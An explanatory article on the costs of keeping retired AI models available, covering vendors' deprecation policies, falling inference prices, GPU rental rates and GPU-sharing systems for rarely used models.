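# Falling inference costs and the economics of keeping legacy AI models available

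## What happens when an AI model is retired?

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, as an option in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It continued to sell access to the model through its API, which lets other software use the company's models, and announced no change there (OpenAI, 2026).

AI companies routinely retire models, much as software firms stop supporting old versions of a program. Each retirement applies to a particular service (an app, an API or a cloud company's catalogue), and the dates often differ. After a model is withdrawn from a service, an ordinary request for it there either fails or goes to another model. ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that customers set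 up for particular jobs.

### Weights, tokens and the machines that run them

A language model consists mainly of its weights, usually billions of numbers produced by training. With the right software and hardware, they are enough to run the model. The weights of a finished release don't change. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, describes the weights of every generally available model in its catalogue as fixed. A newer model has different weights, so it may do most jobs better but lack the manner a user liked in the old one.

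Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and serving means offering this to users. The software first splits the user's text into tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. The machine then combines those tokens with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the next token of the answer, and repeats the calculation for each token after that. Ordinary processors are slow at this work, so developers use GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed for drawing images that do thousands of these calculations at once.

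Much of the economics of old models comes from the difference between storing a model and keeping it ready to use. While a model is running, its weights normally sit in the GPU's own fast memory, which is scarce. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, and the standard version of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Keeping the model ready therefore occupies at least two of these chips, however few people use it, whereas a cheap portable drive could store the same 140 gigabytes.

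### Apps, APIs and resellers

Users of a consumer app such as ChatGPT pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, and the developer decides which models appear in the menu. API customers are usually businesses or programmers. Their software specifies the exact model version, and they normally pay by the token, so an old model's API revenue rises in proportion to its use.

Cloud companies also resell models from many developers through their own APIs, and they can set their own retirement dates. Anthropic withdrew its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model from its own API on 30 November 2026. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells the model through its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives its end date there as 8 April 2027. The gap was much longer for Claude Sonnet 3, which Anthropic retired from its own platform in July 2025. AWS scheduled its last withdrawal of that model, in its Canadian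 region, for 27 November 2026, sixteen months later.

A reseller can also stop offering a model before its developer does. In June 2026 Microsoft listed 1 October 2026 as the end of ordinary GPT-4o service on its cloud, while OpenAI's developer documentation now has the model's remaining API versions running until 14 January 2027. Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, which have had extra training on a customer's own examples, until October 2027. Not every reseller can freely choose when to retire a model. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the policy for models that joined Bedrock from September 2026, ties OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to OpenAI's end-of-life terms. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is still available therefore has to check each service separately.

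### Labels and notice

Developers mark the stages of a model's life with labels. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses four:

- *Active*: Anthropic fully supports and recommends the model.
- *Legacy*: the model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later.
- *Deprecated*: the model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it, names a replacement and assigns a retirement date.
- *Retired*: the model is no longer available, and requests to it fail.

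Anthropic applies these definitions a little loosely. In early December 2026, no model in its status table had the legacy label, and one deprecated model, Claude Mythos Preview, still had no retirement date six months after its deprecation. Anthropic has also changed its definition of a deprecated model, which in October 2025 was one closed to new customers but open to existing ones. The current definition leaves out that restriction.

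Other companies use the same words for different things. On Bedrock, a "legacy" model already has an end date and is unavailable to new customers. Microsoft warns customers that a model described as "deprecated" in its documentation still runs, while a model marked "Deprecated" in its software interface no longer responds to requests. Below, "deprecated" means still running but no longer recommended, with an end date set or forthcoming, and "retired" means withdrawn from a given service.

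Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months each in 2025, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. OpenAI states a longer minimum for its API, six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, with exceptions for safety and compliance. It announced the end of the last API versions of GPT-4o on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, which meets the minimum for variants but not the one for generally available models. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT only fifteen days before it happened.

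What happens after the end date also depends on the service. Anthropic's API returns an error, so a customer's program breaks if it still calls the retired model. ChatGPT moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models. Microsoft automatically switches many of its customers to a replacement unless they have turned that setting off.

### From deletion to publication

A developer has several options once a model leaves its main service. The table lists them from least access to most.

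| Outcome | Who can use the model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Weights deleted | Nobody | Nobody |
| Weights stored but unused | Nobody outside the developer | The developer, for storage |
| Access on application | People and firms that the developer approves | Usually the applicant, by the token or for reserved machines; the developer covers any shortfall |
| Access for paying users | Subscribers to the app | Subscribers, through their ordinary fee; the developer covers any shortfall |
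| Ordinary access | Anyone who can use the service | Users by the token or by subscription; the developer where use is free |
| Weights published | Anyone with suitable hardware, or a customer of someone who has it | Whoever runs the model |

Deleting every copy of a model's weights rules out all the other outcomes, but developers seem to do this rarely. The technology journalist Caswell wrote in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) that retirement "almost never means completely deleting the model". Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a user's request fails in the same way whether the model was deleted or stored. Some developers have made public commitments to keep weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weight preservation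 does not by itself let the public use the model.

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paying users of its app and to API customers who apply. Both arrangements are forms of legacy access, meaning continued use of an older model under restrictions. The Decoder reported the decision as an exception to Anthropic's usual practice of shutting older models down entirely.

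Large customers can sometimes arrange to keep using a retired model. OpenAI invites developers who want to keep a model past its API shutdown to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for one customer. Bedrock's rules also allow for a private arrangement between a customer and the model's developer. A bank that has built a product on an old model may therefore be able to pay to keep using it, but an individual subscriber who likes talking to the same model doesn't have this option.

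In the last months before their end date on Amazon Bedrock, some older models enter a period AWS calls public extended access. Active customers can keep using the model but should expect to pay a higher price, set by the model's developer. Sonnet 4.5 enters this period on 8 January 2027. The higher price shifts part of the cost of keeping a model available to the customers who still want it, at least for a few months.

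In the last option in the table, the developer gives up control of the weights. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models for download under licence. When Amazon dropped the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, from Bedrock in July 2026, anyone with a copy and enough GPUs could still run it. Access widens steadily down the table, while the developer's costs start close to nothing for stored weights, rise as it serves more people at its own expense, and fall back towards nothing once other people run the model on their own machines.

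### Two different costs

The first cost is keeping a model available. It covers the GPUs that hold the weights, the staff who maintain the software around them, and the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same machines and people. Developers commonly cite this cost when they explain a retirement. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, and that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. If so, keeping ten old models available costs about ten times as much as keeping one. The company has not said how much this costs. OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o lets it concentrate on the models that most people use.

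The second cost is what the developer loses by retiring the model. When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If all of them paid $20 a month, the usual American price of ChatGPT Plus, and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year. The true figure is probably well below that, because many people who complain about a change keep their subscriptions and move to the newer model.

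Public anger is a poor measure of this loss for the same reason. Nairametrics (2026) quoted a customer of three years who wrote "Now, it's over" after the announcement. But the rest of his post complained about restrictions on what GPT-4o would discuss while it was still running, so even such a clear departure is hard to attribute to the retirement alone. Bad publicity can also harm a company even if no customers cancel, and that harm is hard for outsiders to measure.

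For businesses, the main burden is migration. Anthropic advises its customers to find out where their software still uses a deprecated model, test the replacement on their own tasks well before the end date, and change their code. Customers that have fine-tuned a model have more to redo. Customers do this work first, and it becomes a cost to the developer or reseller only when they threaten to leave, or when so many depend on one model that the seller expects to profit more by delaying its retirement. Microsoft appears to have decided that a delay was worthwhile for GPT-4o. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of the model for existing customers. Its announcement, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), cited hundreds of customers who had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models.

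Some losses appear in neither set of accounts, though a developer may care about them. Researchers can no longer run comparisons with a retired model, and people who were attached to it lose something they valued. Anthropic lists both among the downsides of retirement, along with risks to safety and, more speculatively, to the welfare of the models.

A developer that looked only at money would keep a model available for as long as the cost of keeping it (K) stayed below the cost of retiring it (R). Cheaper inference can lower K, though perhaps only part of it. User pressure, meaning cancellations, petitions, protests and publicity, raises R, and it is decisive when a model stays available but would have been retired without it. This raises three questions: whether falling inference costs lower K for a particular old model, and by enough to bring it below R; which reasons for retirement would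 remain even if K were zero; and whether a lower K gives users' campaigns more or less influence over which models stay available.

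## Does the falling price of AI reach old models?

Only part of the fall in AI prices reaches old models. The price of getting a given standard of work from an AI model has fallen very fast since 2022, but much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. A developer can't get that saving without replacing the old model, so the fall in prices doesn't mean that an old model now costs almost nothing to keep.

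### The price of a capability

Some of the most quoted figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its researchers chose several levels of performance on each of six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each level, they identified every model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, then fitted a trend to these record lows. The price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When the researchers left out data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold.

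One of these levels was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, a model that reached this score cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reached it for $15 that November, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 the following March, and Microsoft's Phi 4 for $0.12 in December 2024. The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months, but a customer who stayed with the original GPT-4 got none of that reduction. Epoch's data record only one price for that model, $37.50.

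These figures track the lowest price at which any model reaches a given level of performance. A decision about retiring a model depends instead on what it costs to keep serving that particular set of weights. People easily confuse the two. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a statistic from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of a model performing at GPT-3.5's level fell more than 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. In Epoch's data, the model at $0.07 is Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model from Google.

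### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. They measured the cost of completing a benchmark by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. The number of tokens matters because reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, so they can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

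A newer estimate is slightly higher. In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI put the fall at 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They also counted the tokens each model used. In their most striking example, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, reaching a certain score on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

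Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's 50-fold: they counted the tokens models used, they studied a later period, and they had far more models per benchmark. The first two don't explain much. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price trends, and when it checked six of the trends against the full cost of running the benchmarks, the largest gap was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the early years, but Epoch found the fastest falls after January 2024, and the data Gundlach and colleagues used begin only three months later.

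The choice of performance levels probably explains more. Epoch set its levels at new records and tracked the price of matching them. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates compound to roughly 75-fold and just under fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found faster falls at higher levels, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond to 31-fold for the best. An old model's performance stopped being a record long ago, so the slower rates better indicate how quickly newer models undercut it.

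Zhu (2026, *The Price of Intelligence*) reached the lowest estimate by covering the whole market, not only its cheapest models. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, then estimated how the price of equally capable models changed between January 2025 and July 2026. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the fall came in 2025, and prices showed no clear movement in the first seven months of 2026.

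Zhu's main figure is a price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens for a job. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the results can't show whether that price rose or fell. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. Even the per-token estimate depends on which benchmarks go into the scale and how Zhu treats errors in it, with central values ranging from about 29% to 59% a year.

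All of these studies also rely on benchmarks, and developers can tune their models for them. The exact rate of price decline is therefore uncertain, but every central estimate shows that a given capability became cheaper per token or per test.

### What happened to the price of individual models

Zhu also tracked each model's own posted price from month to month, and those prices fell by only 7% a year. In the three months when the price of capability dropped most, models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the change. The drop in September 2025, for example, came from new models, mainly the smaller versions of GPT-5. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period, so all the improvement in value came from the greater capability of newer models.

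While assembling their data, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which the token price of a proprietary model had changed. Some older models became more expensive, generally because the cheapest platforms had stopped offering them. The study leaves these increases out of its estimates. This is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but it means the estimates don't reflect the higher prices faced by customers who wanted the old models.

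A model can seem to have become cheaper when only a newer version with the same name costs less. According to Epoch AI, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens and the August 2024 version cost $4.38. Programmers had to switch to the newer version to get the lower price.

The prices of old models do sometimes fall. Epoch lists a cut in GPT-3's price from $60 to $20 in 2022. The price of Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model with published weights, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024. Several companies could host Llama 2 and compete for the same customers, which tends to push the price towards the cost of serving. A developer with sole control of a model's weights has less reason to cut its price when serving becomes cheaper, so a flat price doesn't prove that the cost is flat.

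Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model and so don't get the full saving, as Pplware reports. A person attached to an old model is the extreme case, because that person wants to avoid switching.

### Where the savings come from

We can't tell from posted prices how far the cost of running an old model has fallen, but the causes of the general decline give some idea. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to hardware, algorithms and competition. They assume that the cost of hardware for a given performance falls by 30% a year, a 1.4-fold improvement. To isolate competition, they compare proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download and run. Hosts of open-weight models can't charge much more than the cost of the machines, so a faster fall in proprietary prices suggests that developers are accepting thinner margins.

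On GPQA Diamond, the cheapest models at each level fell 5.3-fold a year overall and 4.6-fold among open-weight models. Dividing 4.6 by the hardware improvement leaves 3.2 for algorithms, and dividing 5.3 by 4.6 leaves about 1.2 for competition:

5.3 ≈ 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.2 (competition)

The same calculation for AIME, a mathematics benchmark, gives a similar figure for algorithms (3.3) but a different one for competition (2.5). The algorithms estimate for GPQA Diamond also has a wide 90% interval, from 1.5 to 6.8. The hardware figure is the steadiest, but only because the study takes a single value from earlier work.

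The largest part, algorithms, is the hardest to apply to an old model. Gundlach and colleagues define it broadly to include better training data and new model designs as well as better ways of running a model. One such design, the mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's weights for each token. Another technique is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

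Developers can also overtrain a small model, training it for longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes distillation and overtraining as ways of converting training compute into cheaper inference. It cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can make each answer about ten times cheaper. Both methods produce new weights. A developer could distil a popular old model into a smaller, cheaper one, but its users would be talking to a different model trained to imitate the original.

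*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) separates three causes of falling prices: how much computing a dollar buys, how efficiently software runs a model's parameters (its weights), and how much performance developers get from each parameter. Cheaper computing and more efficient software can make a model less expensive to run even if its weights never change, but better performance per parameter mostly requires new training. The studies above don't estimate the effect of serving software separately, so their results don't directly show how much could be saved on an old model.

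### Which savings can an old model share?

| Source of saving | Can it reach an old model? | What the developer has to do | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, smaller models | No | Train a replacement | They come from a different model |
| Newer chips | Yes | Move the model and test it there | Usually only rounding differences |
| Batching | Yes, with enough traffic | Run the model on current serving software | Usually only rounding differences |
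| Faster attention code | Usually | Adapt the code to the model's design | Usually only rounding differences |
| Speculative decoding | Usually | Find or train a small helper model | None in principle |
| Quantization | Usually | Convert the weights and test the result | Some answers change |
| Thinner margins | The price falls but the cost doesn't | Accept less profit | None |

The saving from moving to newer chips is the simplest to estimate. At a decline of 30% a year, the cost of the hardware needed for a fixed amount of work halves in about two years. That saving is worthwhile, but far smaller than a 50-fold fall.

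Batching means processing several users' requests together. A GPU spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and with batching, one fetch can serve dozens of users. It works with both old and new models but needs a steady flow of requests. A rarely used model may have only one or two requests to process at any moment, so batching helps it little.

Attention is the part of the calculation in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Serving software stores intermediate results in the KV cache so that the machine doesn't repeat the work for every new token. Engineers have also written faster attention kernels (the low-level programs that run this calculation on a GPU) that move less data in and out of memory. They can often adapt these kernels to an older model without changing what it computes. Sparse attention does change the computation by skipping some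 comparisons between tokens, so a model that learned to use all of them may give worse answers.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The standard method accepts or rejects these predictions in a way that preserves the large model's probabilities, so users should get the same kind of answer sooner. The savings depend on how often the small model predicts correctly. An old model with an unusual style might need a small model trained on the old model's output.

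Quantization stores each weight with less precision. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* names it, along with distillation, as a notable cause of falling prices. With one byte per weight instead of two, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would fit on one H100 instead of two, with a little memory left for users' conversations.

Unlike the other serving techniques, quantization changes the weights, which could matter to people who are attached to a model. Developers usually test quantized models on benchmarks, whose scores may not visibly change after a small loss of precision. But a model can answer just as many science questions correctly and still be a little less funny or warm. There seems to be little public evidence on whether devoted users notice. A developer could test this by showing them unlabelled answers from both versions. If they can't tell the difference,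 quantization is an easy way to make an old model cheaper to run, but if they can, it might remove what they liked about the model.

Most of these improvements also take engineering work, which costs the same however few users a model has. Old models can therefore miss out on savings that would work on them. Suppose $50,000 of work would halve the cost of serving a model. If the model costs $10 million a year to serve, the work pays for itself in four days. If it costs $50,000 a year, that takes two years, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

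PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. If a developer accepted a thinner margin and cut an old model's price in the same way, its customers would benefit, but the cost of keeping the model (K) would stay the same. Unless the lower price brought in enough extra use, the developer would also earn less from the model, so the cost of retiring it (R) would fall.

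### Claude Opus 3 against newer models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Epoch AI lists it at $30 per million tokens, on the same three-to-one blend, and records no later price change. If the price had fallen at Epoch's median rate of 50-fold a year, it would have been about two cents by the time Anthropic retired the model in January 2026.

Newer models did become that much cheaper, or nearly. The table compares Opus 3's price with the prices of models that scored higher in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The prices come from Epoch. GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale when Opus 3 came out.

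| Date | Model ranked above Opus 3 | Price per million tokens | Opus 3's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 2 |
| Mid-May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | 4 |
| Late May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | 14 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.26 | 115 |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 231 |

The price gap grew from twofold to more than 200-fold in six months, while the price of Opus 3 did not change. It had become very hard for a business to justify staying with Opus 3 if it only wanted answers of that standard, but none of the cheaper models was a true substitute for someone who preferred Opus 3's manner.

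The difference within Anthropic's range is much smaller. Anthropic names Opus 4.8 as the recommended replacement for Opus 3, and the newest Opus model is Opus 5.5. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The three-to-one blend is (3 × $4 + $20) ÷ 4, or $8, so Opus 3 cost 3.75 times as much per token. The gap per answer may be smaller still, or even disappear, because newer models often reason at length. If Opus 5.5 used 3.75 times as many tokens as Opus 3, in the same proportions, the two would cost the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on their benchmarks had risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as token prices generally declined.

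These list prices don't show what it costs Anthropic to serve either model. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and Zhu warns that prices may differ greatly from costs because companies subsidise some products and price others strategically. The $30 may have included a large margin, in which case Opus 3 could be much cheaper to keep than its price implies, or the model may have been expensive to run. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell which.

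### Cheaper to keep, but dearer by comparison

An old model can become cheaper to serve and still become more expensive relative to newer models. Suppose an old model and a newer one of equal ability both cost $10 per million tokens to serve. The developer keeps moving the old model to newer chips, which cuts its cost by 30% a year, to $4.90 after two years. Meanwhile, newer models lower the price of the same ability by a factor of five each year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. If their serving costs fall as fast as their prices, the cheapest of them costs $0.40 after two years, and the old model costs about twelve times as much.

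The fall to $4.90 lowers K, so if R hasn't changed, the developer may now find it worth keeping a model it would have retired two years earlier. A developer short of GPUs will care more about the twelvefold gap, because the same GPUs could do far more work running the newer model.

The gap also tends to reduce the number of people using the old model. Businesses that want a certain standard at the lowest price have a strong reason to switch, so the remaining users are mostly those who want that particular model or haven't yet done the work of moving. As the others leave, the old model brings in less money, and fewer people share the cost of the GPUs that hold its weights.

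## What does it cost to keep a rarely used model running?

Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows "roughly linearly" with their number, but that could mean a few thousand dollars a year per model or many millions. GPU rental prices and published experiments on serving many models at once allow a rough estimate.

### The cost of one copy

The cost of a token depends on the hourly cost of the hardware and the number of tokens it produces in that hour:

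cost per token = hourly hardware cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the possible output that users ask for. The hourly cost stays the same when they ask for less, so halving utilisation doubles the cost per token.

A model with 400 billion weights at one byte each, for example, needs 400 GB of GPU memory to hold them. Five H100s would hold the weights but leave no space for users' conversations, so suppose the developer uses a server with eight. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the mid-October rental price of an H100, based on an index of actual transactions. At that price, one copy of the model costs 8 × $2.74 = $21.92 an hour, or about $192,000 a year. Covering the rental alone would take 800 subscribers paying $20 a month.

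Batching is the reason the cost per token varies so much. Suppose each reading of the weights takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token for everyone in the batch. A lone user then gets 50 tokens a second, while 40 users together get 2,000 at the same hourly cost. (Real servers slow down somewhat as the batch grows.) Taking 2,000 tokens a second as full load gives these costs:

| Utilisation | Average output (tokens per second) | Hardware cost per million tokens |
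|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | $3.04 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $6.09 |
| 10% | 200 | $30.44 |
| 2% | 40 | $152.22 |

At 2% utilisation, fewer than one person on average is receiving an answer at any moment. If the developer charged $30 per million tokens, the blended price of Claude Opus 3, it would cover its hardware costs at about 10% utilisation. At Opus 5.5's blended price of $8, it would need 38% utilisation. Both thresholds are probably too high, because most tokens in that blend are input, which GPUs process faster than output.

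The full-load speed is an assumption, and a well-tuned server might be several times faster. That would lower the cost per token but not the $192,000, which depends only on the number of GPUs and their price. Faster attention code and speculative decoding therefore save almost nothing on a nearly idle model with its own server. Cheaper chips can lower the cost, and so can quantization, because it may let the model fit on fewer GPUs.

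### GPU rents rose in 2026

Other measures of the H100's rental price are higher. EconoTimes also reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same week. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn put the price at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Amazon sells prepaid blocks of eight H100s for $5.97 per GPU-hour.

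| Price per GPU-hour | One copy for a year | Cost per million tokens at 2% utilisation | Subscribers needed at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | $192,000 | $152 | 800 |
| $3.28 (Ornn, September) | $230,000 | $182 | 960 |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | $247,000 | $196 | 1,030 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $418,000 | $332 | 1,740 |

Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware for a given level of performance gets 30% cheaper each year. This describes a long-run trend, but GPU rents rose in 2026. H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the increase partly to soaring demand for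 Anthropic's newer models. At market prices, the cost of keeping an old model (K) therefore rose for a developer that left it on the same H100s all year.

Running a rarely used model on older hardware may cost less. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted rental prices by chip generation. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A developer could leave old models on chips it no longer wants for new ones, as long as those chips have enough memory and still work reliably.

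### Spare copies and busy models

One copy isn't enough for a dependable service, because the model becomes unavailable whenever its server fails. Two copies in each of three regions would cost $1.15 million a year at the lowest price in the table, equal to the annual revenue from 4,800 subscribers. That is a lot to spend on a model with a few hundred users, but it is a very small expense for a large developer. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in April 2026. Keeping six copies of each of ten old models would cost $11.5 million a year, about 0.05% of that revenue.

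GPT-4o had many more users when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Fortune estimated that 100,000 people used it each day. If each received 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, they would need 500 million tokens a day. The example server can produce 173 million tokens a day at full load, so at 30% average utilisation the developer would need ten servers, costing $1.9 million a year. That equals the revenue from 8,000 subscribers, or 8% of the 100,000 users. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the real cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

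Retiring a rarely used model saves nearly the whole cost of its server, because a popular model can fit the few extra users into its existing batches. When a developer retires a busy model, most of its users move to another model and take up GPU time there, so the developer saves only the difference in serving cost between the two.

### Letting models share GPUs

Cloud companies that host hundreds of models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Alibaba's cloud, 94.1% of the 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. The unpopular models took up about seven GPUs each on average, and about 16 times as much GPU capacity per request as the popular ones. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week record of 89 models on Alibaba's systems. The median active model was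 idle in 96% of the observed hours, and 83% of the models were active in fewer than 20% of those hours.

Model pooling reduces this waste by letting many models share one set of GPUs. In its simplest form, the models take turns:

1. A request arrives for model B while the GPUs hold model A.
2. The system finishes A's current answer, or pauses it and copies its intermediate results to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory.
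3. It removes A's weights from the GPUs, keeping a copy in ordinary memory or on disk.
4. It loads B's weights and prepares the serving software to run B.
5. B answers the request. If no more requests arrive for a set time, the system unloads it.

The wait depends mostly on the fourth step. In a cold start, the weights are on disk and the serving software isn't running, so a large model can take minutes to become ready. If the weights are already in ordinary memory and the software is running, the model can be ready in a few seconds.

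A GPU can also keep several models in memory at once. This avoids reloading them, but memory soon runs out, since an 80 GB GPU can hold at most two models of 14 billion weights each at two bytes per weight.

Taking turns works less well than the long idle periods suggest, because a language model takes many seconds to finish an answer. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for the number of models that are answering something at any moment:

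expected busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In the formula, M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests each model receives per second, and T is the time it takes to answer a request. In the paper's data, a model received a request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. Nearly half the models were therefore busy at any moment, so a GPU that had to finish each answer before switching models could serve fewer than three models. Very unpopular models are easier to pool. If each model received one request every ten minutes, the formula gives fewer than three busy models out of a hundred.

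Aegaeon, the pooling system that Xiang and colleagues built for Alibaba, can switch models in the middle of an answer because a GPU can generate text faster than the user needs it. In one of their examples, three models share a GPU that takes 25 milliseconds to produce each token, while the service promises users a token every 100 milliseconds. In each round, every model runs for three seconds and produces 120 tokens. The round takes 12 seconds, including three seconds for switching. A user receiving ten tokens a second also takes 12 seconds to get through 120, so the answer appears without interruption even though the GPU spends three-quarters of the time on switching and the other two models.

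Switching has to be fast for this to work. Before the researchers' changes, starting the software for a model with 13 billion weights took up to 26.9 seconds, most of it spent on steps other than loading the weights. Aegaeon keeps most of the software running and replaces only the parts specific to each model. This and other changes cut switching time by up to 97%, to under a second for the small models they tested.

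The researchers report that Aegaeon served 70 models on 16 GPUs, an average of 4.4 models per GPU. Their figure of up to seven per GPU counts only the ten GPUs that wrote the answers, not the six that processed users' input. More persuasively, Alibaba's use of the system reduced the GPUs needed for 47 models from 1,192 to 213, or from about 25 per model to fewer than five, including spare capacity. The team saw no service disruptions or missed speed targets over 70 hours of monitoring. With the same 82% saving, the example model's share of the hardware cost would fall from $192,000 a year to about $34,000.

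Taking turns can also fail when several models become busy at once. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic at two other hosting companies and on Chatbot Arena. On one of the hosts, the average model was idle more than 70% of the time, but different groups of models were repeatedly active at the same time. During these bursts, a system in which models only took turns spent much of its time reloading weights, while one that kept models in memory side by side left half the GPU memory occupied but unused.

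Prism combines the two approaches by moving memory between models as demand changes. Each model reserves a large range of memory addresses, but the system assigns physical memory to those addresses only when needed, in 2 MB pieces. In tests with 58 models and up to 32 H100s, this in the best cases cut costs by more than half with the same response times. The researchers have published the memory-sharing part of the software, and companies run it on more than 10,000 GPUs.

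### How long would people wait?

The savings depend heavily on how quickly a model has to start answering. Alibaba's target in the main Aegaeon tests was ten seconds to the first token. With a five-second limit, Aegaeon supported at least 50% more models than the alternatives. With a three-second limit, which Xiang and colleagues consider adequate for a chatbot, it supported at least 12.5% more. With a two-second limit, it had no advantage over keeping models side by side.

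*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) measured how much more idle GPU time a company can use if its models wake faster. The system, built at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, puts an idle model to sleep by moving its weights to ordinary memory, then lends the GPUs to less urgent jobs. The researchers replayed a week of traffic from 1,100 GPUs that served rarely used models. If a model could wake in about five seconds, the company could lend out 38% of the GPU time using one fixed rule, or 46% with a rule tuned for each service. With a four-minute cold start, it could lend out less than 8%.

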